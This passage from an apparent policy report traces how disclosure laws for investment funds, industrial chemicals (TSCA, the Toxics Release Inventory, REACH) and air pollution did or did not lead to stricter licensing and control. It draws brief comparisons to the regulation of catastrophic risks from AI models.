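A federal disclosure law at first left stricter state rules in place, but later became part of the argument for removing them. Federal preemption of state AI laws could have a similar effect if it came with only disclosure duties. The treatment of mutual funds was less one-sided, because Congress had already placed strict federal limits on them.

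### Investment funds

In 1935 Congress ordered the SEC to study investment funds, which pool investors' money to buy securities, and to recommend what to do about them. The report was due in January 1937, but the first part did not reach Congress until 1938. SEC staff sent the funds detailed questionnaires and held public hearings. They found insiders who had sold unwanted securities to the funds they ran, funds that owned other funds in complicated layers, and dangerous levels of borrowing.

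The Investment Company Act of 1940 went well beyond requiring funds to disclose these practices. It barred most deals between a fund and its insiders unless the SEC allowed them, required funds to have some independent directors, and limited their borrowing. A fund with a fixed number of shares, for example, could issue debt only if its assets were worth at least three times what it would then owe.

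Suppose a fund holds $30 million in investments and owes $20 million. If the investments lose a third of their value, the shareholders are left with nothing. Under the 1940 limit, the fund could have borrowed only $10 million, and the same loss would have reduced the shareholders' stake from $20 million to $10 million.

Sommer described the Act as an aberration in a system built on disclosure. It requires individual permission for some arrangements that break the standard rules, but it is not merit review, since the SEC does not decide whether a fund's investments are wise. Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade all day like ordinary stocks, did not fit the 1940 rules, so from the early 1990s their sponsors needed exemptions from the SEC. In 2019 the agency replaced most of these case-by-case decisions with a general rule.

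Funds are therefore a real example of stricter control following disclosure, only seven years after the Securities Act. However, the SEC got much of its evidence by questioning the industry under an order from Congress, rather than by reading prospectuses. The order also prompted further action, because it gave an expert agency a deadline for recommending it. The industry also had good reason to cooperate, because its reputation had not recovered from the losses of 1929. It objected to the SEC's first bill but then negotiated a version it could support.

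### Whether the power to refuse explains the choice

Brandeis's argument depends on the buyer's ability to refuse. An investor who dislikes a promoter's fee can decline to invest, or can spread the money across many companies to limit the loss if one fails. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal started with help from an AI model may never have used the model, and could not have avoided the risk by reading the developer's safety report. Expert readers protect other investors because their judgment affects the share price, but they have no similar way to protect a bystander.

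In the 1930s, Congress went beyond disclosure to address some risks to bystanders. Binz and Graham quote its complaint that speculation had reduced the credit available for trade and industry, which hurt people who had never bought a share. Congress responded in part by directing the Federal Reserve, through the Securities Exchange Act, to limit how much people could borrow to buy stocks.

Still, the power to refuse can't be the whole explanation. Patients could refuse a medicine and investors could refuse a fund, yet Congress regulated funds in 1940 and required drug approval in 1962. Buyers of both had trouble judging what they were getting. A bad medicine could also kill patients, and a fund's managers could change its risks after investors had bought in.

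The doubts about official judgment in 1933 had little to do with whether investors had consented to the risk. Similar doubts about an AI licensing authority apply whether the potential victims are customers or bystanders, but they do not make disclosure an adequate protection while officials build expertise. An AI developer's customers, lenders and insurers can refuse to deal with it after reading an alarming report, but they have much less reason to do so if the danger is to strangers, unless the law would make the developer pay for the harm.

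## The US Toxic Substances Control Act since 1976

People who live downstream of a factory can't refuse the chemicals it uses the way an investor can turn down a bad bond. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers most industrial chemicals but not drugs, food or pesticides. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and report some of what they knew about existing ones. The EPA could also order tests and ban chemicals, but it often could not meet the burdens of proof for doing so. Congress did not overhaul the Act until 2016.

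### New chemicals

Under the original Act, a company had to send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice described the chemical, its intended uses, the expected production volume and any test results the company already had. The EPA could object during the review period, but if it took no action, the company could go ahead.

The Act did not specify a minimum set of test data that every notice had to include. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2005 review, *Chemical Regulation*, cites the EPA's estimate that about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. Most contained no test data of any kind. Testing could take more than a year, and some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to test voluntarily.

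When test data were missing, EPA scientists assessed each new chemical by comparing it with tested chemicals of similar structure. In a 2001 study of polymers by PPG Industries, the EPA's models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about the growth of algae in roughly a quarter of cases. Officials thought the models erred on the side of caution. To improve the models, they also wanted studies showing that chemicals were harmless, but companies generally did not have to submit such studies for products already on sale.

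The forecasts in a notice could also go out of date. A company could greatly increase production or find new uses for a chemical without filing again, unless the EPA had written a rule requiring a new notice. The EPA had written such rules for about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted by 2005.

Even so, the EPA's power to object had some effect. Its reviews led to action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after officials said they planned restrictions or wanted tests. Another 1,200 or so chemicals came under orders that required workplace controls, or toxicity tests once production reached a certain level. The EPA couldn't directly compel a company to test a new chemical at this stage, but it could limit production until it had enough data. Some companies would have dropped their plans anyway, because they doubted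 a chemical would sell well enough to pay for the tests.

### Chemicals already on the market

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. The Act grandfathered them, so their makers never had to file a premanufacture notice. The EPA could examine their risks but had no general duty or timetable for doing so.

To make companies test one of these chemicals, the EPA had to issue a rule. It first had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and people or the environment were or might be substantially exposed to it.

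The risk route was circular, because officials needed evidence of danger before they could order the tests that would supply it. The exposure route avoided that problem, but officials had to estimate how many people came into contact with a chemical, how it entered their bodies, and how much they absorbed over what period. They rarely had measurements. Finishing a test rule took between 2 and 10 years.

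GAO counted the results after 26 years of reviews:

| EPA action on existing chemicals by 2005 | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| Required tests by rule | 185 |
| Negotiated testing agreements with companies | About 60 |
| Reviewed risks internally | About 2% of the original 62,000 |
| Restricted under its main power over existing chemicals | 5 chemicals or groups of chemicals |

The five included PCBs, which Congress had specifically banned in the Act, and asbestos, over which the EPA later lost in court.

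Industry representatives told GAO that the EPA could get the evidence it needed to require new tests by first ordering companies to submit their existing data. The EPA replied that each step required its own rule, and that the first alone could take months or years. The companies had a point about the law, but the EPA had issued only about seven test orders a year, and adding a step would not have sped up the process.

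### Handing over data and generating it

TSCA treated reporting and testing as separate duties. Section 8 dealt mainly with information companies already had. For example, a company that learned of evidence that its chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately. Section 4 dealt with tests that nobody had yet run, and it required the EPA to make the difficult findings.

A strong duty to report combined with a weak duty to test can discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $200,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that the company must report, and that reporting it would lose the company $2 million in sales. The expected cost of testing is $600,000, while not testing costs nothing until someone else discovers the harm. Heavier fines for hiding results would make companies more honest about the tests they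 ran, but would not persuade them to run more. A company might still test to reassure customers or to protect itself from lawsuits.

The same problem applies to Alder, the hypothetical AI company. A law that requires developers to publish their existing test results would make Alder reveal its worrying biology result, but a competitor that had never run the experiment would have nothing to reveal. To get results from both, the law would have to require the test or let an official require it.

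Regulators also need to know which tests to require. By 1998 governments had agreed internationally on six basic types of data for an initial screening of a chemical's toxicity and its fate in the environment. The EPA therefore knew what to ask for, and its main obstacle was the lack of an easy way to demand it. AI regulators may lack an easy way to demand tests and may also not know which ones to require.

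Few people could use the information the EPA did receive. Companies claimed some contents as confidential in about 95% of premanufacture notices, and the EPA generally couldn't share confidential material with state regulators or foreign governments. The EPA had the staff to challenge only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. When Illinois regulators studied TSCA data with the cooperation of the EPA and chemical companies, they found toxicity information useful for emergency planning and identified possible violations of state rules.

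### The asbestos ban

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat and causes cancer when people inhale it. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives counted for less than present ones, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million.

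Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic, but they thought the EPA had failed in several ways to support the ban with "substantial evidence". The Act required such evidence for each rule, which is a stricter test than courts usually apply to agency rules.

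The court's most important objection was that the EPA had not properly assessed milder alternatives to a ban. TSCA required the EPA to choose the least burdensome option that would protect people adequately, and listed options ranging from a total ban to warnings and public notices. The court held that before choosing a ban, the EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of the milder options and show that they would not be enough. The EPA had compared a ban only with having no further TSCA rules. It had not calculated the risks under intermediate controls because it believed that no level of exposure was completely safe.

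The EPA had also declined to evaluate the dangers of likely substitutes. A study it commissioned raised doubts about whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes, so the ban might have caused road deaths. Makers of asbestos pipe pointed out that the most likely replacement, PVC, involves a known carcinogen. The court expected the EPA to respond to credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, though not to test every substitute.

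Then there was the cost. The EPA's estimates for several products implied very high spending per life saved:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Total cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
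| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

These figures partly reflect the EPA's choice of method. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, but the EPA counted only lives saved by 2000 and called any later ones "unquantified benefits". The court refused to let unquantified benefits outweigh such large costs. The EPA had also revised its estimates of workers' exposure after the public hearings closed, so manufacturers had no chance to question the new figures. The revision raised the expected benefits by more than a third.

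The EPA had a much better case on brakes and similar products, which accounted for nearly three quarters of the expected benefits. The court said it might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles if the agency had properly considered milder options. It left in place the ban on products that nobody was still making or importing when the EPA issued the rule.

Some of the court's demands were reasonable, since a death caused by a bad brake is as serious as one caused by asbestos. But the EPA had spent ten years on a substance whose harms were unusually well documented, and it still lost. Rothschild (2024), a law review article on the case, reports that many people came to see TSCA as a dead letter, and that after 1991 the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the original Act. The case counts against the argument that disclosure prepares the way for control, because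 the EPA had studies and experienced staff but could not meet the law's standard of proof.

### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 the EPA examined public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies had made or imported in quantities over a million pounds a year. Only 7% had all six basic types of screening data, and 43% had none. That year the agency worked with industry and environmental groups to launch the High Production Volume Challenge, which asked companies to provide the missing data voluntarily. A company could sponsor a chemical by collecting existing studies, using models to predict its properties, or running new tests.

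By the EPA's later count, companies sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals, about twelve times as many as the agency had covered with test rules by 2005. This succeeded in producing information, though sponsorship did not always involve new experiments. In 2005, more than 300 high-volume chemicals still lacked a sponsor. The EPA ordered tests of 17 such chemicals in 2006.

The programme did much less to control risks. GAO found in 2005 that the EPA had not adopted a method for deciding which of the chemicals needed closer study. Even with complete screening data, officials would have had to prove an unreasonable risk and justify each restriction under the standard that the asbestos ban had failed to meet.

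### Why reform took forty years

Congress knew about these problems long before it acted. GAO had criticised the Act in 1994. Its 2005 review coincided with the Kid Safe Chemicals Act, a reform bill from Senators Frank Lautenberg and James Jeffords (Bergeson, *GAO Recommends TSCA Improvements, and a Senate Bill Responds with a Proposal*, 2005). The bill failed, as did several later ones.

Chemical companies had little to gain from early reform because they could sell tens of thousands of chemicals without testing them and rarely faced a ban. The lack of data also made campaigning for reform harder. Drug reformers could point to patients who had died within days of taking a particular medicine, whereas an industrial chemical may cause cancer decades later in people who never knew they were exposed.

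Maine, Washington and California passed laws on toxic chemicals in consumer products in 2008, and several states banned bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, from baby bottles. The European Union's REACH regulation required safety data from companies that sold chemicals there, including American ones. Manufacturers that had been comfortable with a weak federal law now faced different rules in different places, so a stronger EPA looked more attractive to them if its decisions could replace new state restrictions.

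Lautenberg and a Republican senator, David Vitter, introduced a compromise bill in 2013. Preemption of state laws became one of the hardest issues, because California and other states did not want to lose their existing protections. In January 2014 a storage tank in West Virginia leaked a little-studied, grandfathered chemical into a river, and about 300,000 people could not use their tap water. The spill gave reformers a vivid example, but negotiations continued for more than two years. The American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019), a post by the industry's main trade association, reports a House vote of 398 to 1 for the reform and unanimous consent in the Senate.

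The final law preserved state restrictions adopted before April 2016. But once the EPA begins a formal evaluation of a chemical, states generally cannot impose new restrictions on the uses the agency is studying, and its final decision can permanently displace state rules. Premanufacture notices did little to bring about this deal, though their shortcomings helped, because GAO could count the missing tests and give reformers figures that were hard to dispute. Rules elsewhere then gave the industry a reason to accept reform.

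### What the 2016 amendments changed

The largest change for new chemicals was that the EPA's silence no longer allowed a company to proceed. The EPA now has to reach a finding before production can begin:

| EPA finding | What happens |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must ban or restrict it |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or the EPA lacks enough information to judge | The EPA must issue an order that controls the risk, and can require tests |
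| The chemical is likely to involve substantial production and exposure | The EPA must issue an order that controls the risk, and can require tests |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start production |

This moved TSCA from notification to something very close to licensing. But Congress still did not require a minimum data set. A company can file a notice without running new tests, and the EPA decides whether to demand them.

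Congress also largely ended the circular rule that the EPA had to show a chemical may be dangerous before it could require tests to find out. The EPA can now require tests by order, which is quicker than writing a rule, and it no longer has to make that showing if it needs the data to review a notice or carry out a risk evaluation. It must regularly choose existing chemicals for evaluation and decide by set deadlines whether they present an unreasonable risk. It may not consider cost in that decision, though it must do so when choosing among restrictions. Congress deleted the words "least burdensome" but kept the requirement for substantial evidence.

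### The amended Act by 2026

Production now has to wait for an EPA finding, so slow reviews keep new chemicals off the market. Congressional auditors reported in 2023 that over the previous six years the agency had typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. Manufacturers complain about the delays, while some environmental groups think the EPA approves too many chemicals. In August 2026 two organisations challenged its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors, according to *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026).

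The EPA's reviews of existing chemicals have been slow too. In December 2016 the agency chose asbestos as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate, but it did not release a draft risk evaluation until March 2020 (EPA, 2021). In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. Industry groups challenged the ban in court as too strict, and a union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had shown the kind of injury that gives someone standing to sue.

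The ban therefore stands, 47 years after the EPA first announced its interest in regulating asbestos under TSCA and 35 years after it lost most of its first ban. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. But the judges never considered whether the EPA's evidence was good enough, and asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated under TSCA.

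Two months earlier, the same court had examined the evidence for another rule and rejected it. That rule, issued by the EPA in 2024, covered methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and other products. It banned 40 of the solvent's 53 identified uses and set strict limits on workers' exposure for the other 13. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the court objected that the agency had judged the chemical as a whole instead of finding an unreasonable risk for each use. The court also found too little evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment.

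The EPA had weakened its own defence in May 2025 when, under a new administration, it told the court that it would no longer defend two of its earlier legal positions, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). Even so, Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to have significant effects on the whole TSCA programme because it requires a stronger factual record for the EPA's decisions. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test, but the EPA still has to prove its case before it can take an existing chemical off the market.

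A court can also find a rule too weak under the evidence requirement. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, told the EPA to reconsider its restrictions on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because they did not adequately address exposure from waste and sewage sludge. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026) notes that the restrictions stayed in force. By mid-2026 the EPA still had to finalize rules for three other chemicals and propose rules for fourteen, according to the same law firm's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

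The EPA has proposed narrowing its evaluations by dropping the whole-chemical approach and letting officials leave out some uses and exposures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). The Senate has also considered changing the Act. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged senators not to weaken it.

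The 2016 amendments authorized the EPA to charge companies fees for its TSCA work, but only for ten years. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew that authority but would probably not make larger changes.

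## Two chemical reporting laws: the Toxics Release Inventory and REACH

Under TSCA, chemical companies reported mainly to officials, who had to keep much of the material confidential. In 1986 Congress made factories tell the public how much of each toxic chemical they released. The resulting database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), may have helped bring about a stricter law, the 1990 rules on hazardous air pollution. The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, contains both reporting duties and a procedure for requiring approval of the most dangerous substances, so the stricter step did not depend on a later law.

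### What factories had to report

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed nearly 3,000 people by early counts. Congress responded in October 1986 with a law mostly about preparing American towns for chemical accidents. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) as a last-minute addition that attracted little notice. The EPA and most environmental groups took little interest because publishing information seemed weak compared with legal limits on pollution.

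The first reports covered 1987. A manufacturing plant had to file if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or processed more than 75,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The 75,000-pound threshold fell to 25,000 within two years. Congress took the list of more than 300 chemicals from lists New Jersey and Maryland already used. For each chemical, a plant reported how much it had released into air, water and land during the year, and how much waste it had sent elsewhere. Most of these releases were legal, and plants could estimate the amounts instead of measuring them.

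Poje, Dean and Burke (1989), in *Danger Downwind*, a report for the National Wildlife Federation, wrote that the EPA had expected filings from as many as 30,000 plants but had received them from fewer than 19,000. In April 1989 EPA (1989) published the first national totals:

| Where the chemicals went in 1987 | Billion pounds |
|---|---|
| Rivers, lakes and other water | 9.7 |
| Underground wells | 3.2 |
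| Air | 2.7 |
| Off-site treatment and disposal | 2.6 |
| Landfills | 2.4 |
| Municipal sewage plants | 1.9 |

The first row was misleading because sodium sulfate made up 95% of the releases to water. The EPA had already proposed taking it off the list because it does no significant harm. The Los Angeles Times' *1 Chemical Skews Data Listing State First in Toxics, Officials Explain* reported that one plant's sodium sulfate accounted for about 90% of California's total and put the state first in the country.

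The air figure had more political effect. In 1985 Henry Waxman, a California congressman, estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the number as paranoid. The total from their own reports was about 34 times higher.

William Reilly, the head of the EPA, warned that "release does not equal exposure". Factories reported how many pounds of a chemical they released per year, but not how much of it their neighbours breathed in or how dangerous that was.

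### How investors and companies responded

Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) studied what happened when the EPA released company-level data in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release, after adjusting for overall market movements. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

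Investors may have worried about lawsuits, clean-up costs or angry customers. They may also have expected new legislation, since President George H. W. Bush announced a clean air plan the same month. These studies therefore cannot show how well disclosure would have worked if companies had faced no prospect of stricter rules.

Some companies acted before investors had seen the data. Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by 1992 and eventually to zero. Poje and colleagues cited this promise while demanding legislation, although such promises can forestall a law. Graham and Miller write that executives mainly wanted their companies off the published lists of top polluters by the following year. This goal favoured quick changes in cleaning and maintenance over new production methods.

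Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by 46%, and releases to air fell by 61%. Most of the overall decline came in the first five years. Graham and Miller think that publicity accounts for only part of it. For example, three pulp and paper mills produced 40% of the fall in releases to water. One mill had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed equipment under a settlement with the EPA. The 1990 air law also gave companies a reason to cut emissions.

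The inventory also missed some of the largest sources. Metal mines did not have to report until 1998. The next year, 108 of them reported 4.0 billion pounds of releases, compared with 2.3 billion from about 20,700 factories. Even a manufacturer could improve its figures by switching to an unlisted chemical that was just as toxic.

Some of the decline came only from changes in reporting. For example, a plant could reclassify recycling as part of its production process and stop reporting it. Graham and Miller cite a study of reported waste from 1991 to 1994 which found that such changes accounted for half of the reductions.

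De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. The monitors did not always show declines as large as the companies had reported. The study also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large sets of measurements, about 30% of the figures start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9, but the reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit this pattern.

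This isn't proof of deliberate deception, because companies could lawfully estimate their emissions and monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied a similar digit test and found that the lead reports later became more accurate. Still, an agency that relies on companies' own figures needs an independent way to check them.

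### Whether the inventory led to the 1990 air rules

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit them with an "ample margin of safety". In twenty years the agency listed eight and set standards for seven. Only one of the eight, benzene, was among the 50 toxic substances that industry emitted in the greatest volume. The 1990 amendments listed 189 pollutants and gave the EPA ten years to set standards for the industries that emitted them.

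The journalist Cristine Russell reported at the time that some supporters of the reporting law planned to use the data to start a grassroots campaign for tougher environmental laws. In March 1989, before the EPA had announced its totals, Poje and colleagues used the reports to argue for a national law on toxic air pollution. When Reilly presented the figures in April, he said, "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act."

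The legislative record supports a link between the inventory and regulation. In *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, Garrett and Winner (1992) explain that many observers had thought toxic emissions mainly affected workers inside the plants. Citing a 1989 Senate committee report, they say the inventory revealed the extent of the emissions and increased public pressure for regulation. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* also cited the 2.7 billion pounds as evidence that the problem was widespread.

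But the Senate had started work before any factory filed a TRI report, the first of which were due in July 1988. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, trace the 189 pollutants to a list of 224 that a Senate committee drew up in 1987. One of the committee's three sources was the TRI's list of chemicals. The reporting law therefore helped Congress decide which chemicals to regulate before the law had produced any data about them.

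Several other things pushed Congress toward the 1990 rules:

- **The old law had failed in court and in practice.** Some environmental groups argued that an "ample margin of safety" meant no emissions at all of a substance that causes cancer, which would have closed major industries. A 1987 ruling on vinyl chloride rejected that reading but barred the EPA from considering cost when it decided what level was safe.
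- **Accidents continued after Bhopal.** Senator David Durenberger, writing in EPA Journal (1991), cited an EPA database of 11,048 accidental releases in the United States between 1982 and 1986, which caused 309 deaths.
- **The EPA had separate estimates of cancer risk.** In June 1989 Waxman released unpublished figures suggesting that 205 plants might expose their most affected neighbours to a cancer risk above 1 in 1,000. The Los Angeles Times' *High Risks of Cancer Found at 205 Plant Sites* reported that the EPA considered the data too rough for judging individual plants.
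- **A new president wanted a clean air law.** Senator George Mitchell had promoted acid rain bills since 1981 without success. He wrote in the same issue of EPA Journal that Bush's proposal "completely changed the political landscape".

Congress would probably have passed some new rules on toxic air pollution even without the inventory, because they were part of a larger package on smog and acid rain that the president supported. The inventory's data made the need for the rules harder to deny and may have made them stricter. In Pahle and colleagues' terms for policy sequences, disclosure weakened a political barrier.

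The Toxics Release Inventory did much less for the technical problem of deciding what level of exposure was safe. The EPA's summary of the 1990 law gives two estimates of yearly deaths from toxic air pollution, 1,000 to 3,000 in one paragraph and 300 to 1,500 in the next. Congress avoided the question at first by basing the standards on technology. In most industries, existing plants had to control their emissions at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%. Officials could enforce these standards without agreeing on how many people the emissions killed.

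The inventory remained in force after the 1990 law and continued to cover releases to water and land as well as air. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* examined a December 2006 rule that weakened the reporting duty by letting more plants file a short form without detailed figures. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

### REACH, step by step

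In the same month that the EPA loosened its reporting rule, the European Union adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). The law took effect in June 2007 and created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki.

REACH begins with registration. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it before selling it, a rule summed up in the slogan "no data, no market". The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. If the file lacks a basic test, the company generally has to run it or justify leaving it out. For the most expensive tests, many of which use animals, the company submits a proposal and ECHA decides whether the test should go ahead. TSCA had no comparable minimum data requirement. REACH also covered chemicals already on the market, though their makers had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register,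 depending mainly on the quantity and the hazard.

Registration is still a disclosure duty. ECHA checks that a file is complete, but it does not approve the substance. A company registering a new substance can generally start production after three weeks if it hears nothing from ECHA.

In the next step, evaluation, ECHA checks whether the data in a selection of the files meet the legal requirements, while national authorities investigate substances that worry them. Either process can end with a binding demand for more tests. The EPA often struggled to make such demands under the original TSCA.

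A national government, or ECHA at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can then propose a substance for the candidate list of "substances of very high concern". These include substances that cause cancer, damage fertility, or persist in the environment and build up in living things. The substance goes on the list if the national experts on ECHA's committee agree unanimously; otherwise, the Commission decides.

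Once a substance is on the Candidate List, a supplier must also tell business customers if an article contains more than 0.1% of it by weight, and must give consumers the same information within 45 days of a request.

REACH requires approval only at the next step. ECHA recommends candidates for the authorisation list, and the Commission decides with the national governments which to add. Each entry has a deadline for applications and a later sunset date, after which nobody may use the substance or sell it for use without permission, apart from some exempt uses. Applicants must show either that they can adequately control the risk or that the benefits to society outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. For some of the most hazardous substances, they can use only the second argument.

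| Step | What it requires | Number of substances |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company files safety data | 21,551 by the last deadline, in May 2018 |
| Candidate list | Suppliers disclose the substance in their products | 251 entries in November 2025 |
| Authorisation list | Users need permission after the sunset date | 59 entries in 2025 |

Some entries cover groups of chemicals, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Most registered substances were never likely to need authorisation, because they are not dangerous enough. The drop from 251 candidates to 59 is more informative, because officials had already found that every candidate met the legal test for very high concern.

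REACH also gives the authorities a separate power to restrict substances. They must first show that a risk is unacceptable, much as the EPA must under TSCA, and can then ban a use or attach conditions to it throughout the EU.

### Chromium trioxide

Chromium trioxide is used in chrome plating and in coatings that protect aircraft parts from corrosion. Workers who breathe it in can develop lung cancer. Its path through REACH began quickly:

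| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | The registration deadline passed for substances known to cause cancer |
| December 2010 | ECHA put chromium trioxide on the candidate list |
| April 2013 | The Commission put it on the authorisation list |
| March 2016 | The deadline for applications passed |
| September 2017 | The sunset date passed |
| December 2020 | The Commission authorised a group of suppliers to sell it for several uses |
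| April 2023 | The EU's Court of Justice annulled most of that authorisation |
| April 2025 | ECHA proposed replacing authorisation with a restriction |

Officials added chromium trioxide to the candidate list only weeks after the registration deadline, and they had proposed doing so before the deadline. EU law already classified the chemical as a cause of cancer, so the new registration files did not reveal the danger. The case shows how officials can use a legal procedure to act on evidence they already have, but not that REACH's disclosure step produced the evidence for requiring approval.

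The sunset date also did not end all use of the substance. If a company applied in time, it and the customers its application covered could continue past the date until the Commission decided. The suppliers applied in 2015 on behalf of a large number of users. ECHA's committees gave their opinions in September 2016, but the Commission took another four years to decide. For the last three of those years, covered users were still lawfully working with the substance after its sunset date.

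The European Parliament then sued the Commission. The court held that the Commission had granted permission without enough information about workers' exposure, but kept the authorisation in force for up to a year to avoid an abrupt ban. Many users prepared applications of their own. In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to draft a restriction instead. ECHA's proposal would ban chromium trioxide and related compounds except in listed uses that meet limits on emissions and workers' exposure.

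On paper, the companies had a harder task than those in the asbestos case under TSCA, because they had to justify continuing. In practice, the Commission's delay favoured them. Whether a licensing rule shifts the burden of proof depends partly on what a company may do while its application is pending.

The device works better when few companies want to keep using a substance. Officials had no applications to rule on when the sunset date for musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance, passed in August 2014. But many manufacturers had already abandoned it, so the deadline removed a product in decline.

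### Weak files and slow decisions

A file for every substance is less useful if the files are incomplete. In 2018 ECHA carried out 286 compliance checks and found important safety information missing in 211 of them, or 74%. The agency chose files where it suspected problems, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20%, with deadlines at the end of 2023 for larger quantities and the end of 2027 for smaller ones.

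A company with a deficient file can usually keep selling while ECHA drafts its demand, national authorities comment and the company runs the tests. "No data, no market" is therefore much stricter for a missing file than for a poor one. A disclosure law for AI could have the same weakness if officials checked that a developer had published a test report but not whether the tests were any good.

Environmental groups complain that the Commission takes far too long to act after ECHA's committees give their opinions. Industry groups complain about the cost of applications and about not knowing whether they can keep using a substance. The chromium case gives both sides some support.

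In October 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH. It planned a proposal for 2022, postponed it to 2023, and then left it to the next Commission, which aimed for the end of 2025. Officials considered making registrations expire after ten years, letting ECHA revoke the registrations of companies that did not supply data, and simplifying authorisation. In September 2025 the Commission's internal review board rejected the supporting impact assessment, and the year ended without a formal proposal to change REACH's main steps.

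### Building the next step into the law

REACH's sunset date takes effect without a further vote, but a substance gets one only after officials put it on the candidate list and then move it to the authorisation list. A trigger that depends on official decisions can stall as easily as a bill in a legislature, and most substances on the candidate list have not moved to the authorisation list.

The US Congress used tougher triggers in 1990, after twenty years of inaction by the EPA. If the agency was more than 18 months late with a standard, large plants had to apply for permits with limits as strict as those the standard should have set. Durenberger explained that this would make the plants install the best technology even if the EPA did nothing.

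Another trigger dealt with the risk that remained after plants had installed the technology. The EPA had six years to study that risk and recommend legislation. If Congress did not act on the recommendation, the agency had to decide for each industry whether tighter limits were necessary. It had to issue them where a carcinogen still left the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of at least one in a million.

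That trigger needed a way to calculate the risk. Garrett and Winner write that the EPA usually assumed the most exposed person stayed beside the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. They expected disputes over whether Congress meant this hypothetical person or a real one. But even a crude convention lets officials apply a numerical threshold. AI regulators have no accepted way to estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, so a trigger based on risk would be hard to enforce. A trigger based on a date, a reported incident or a standard test result would be easier.

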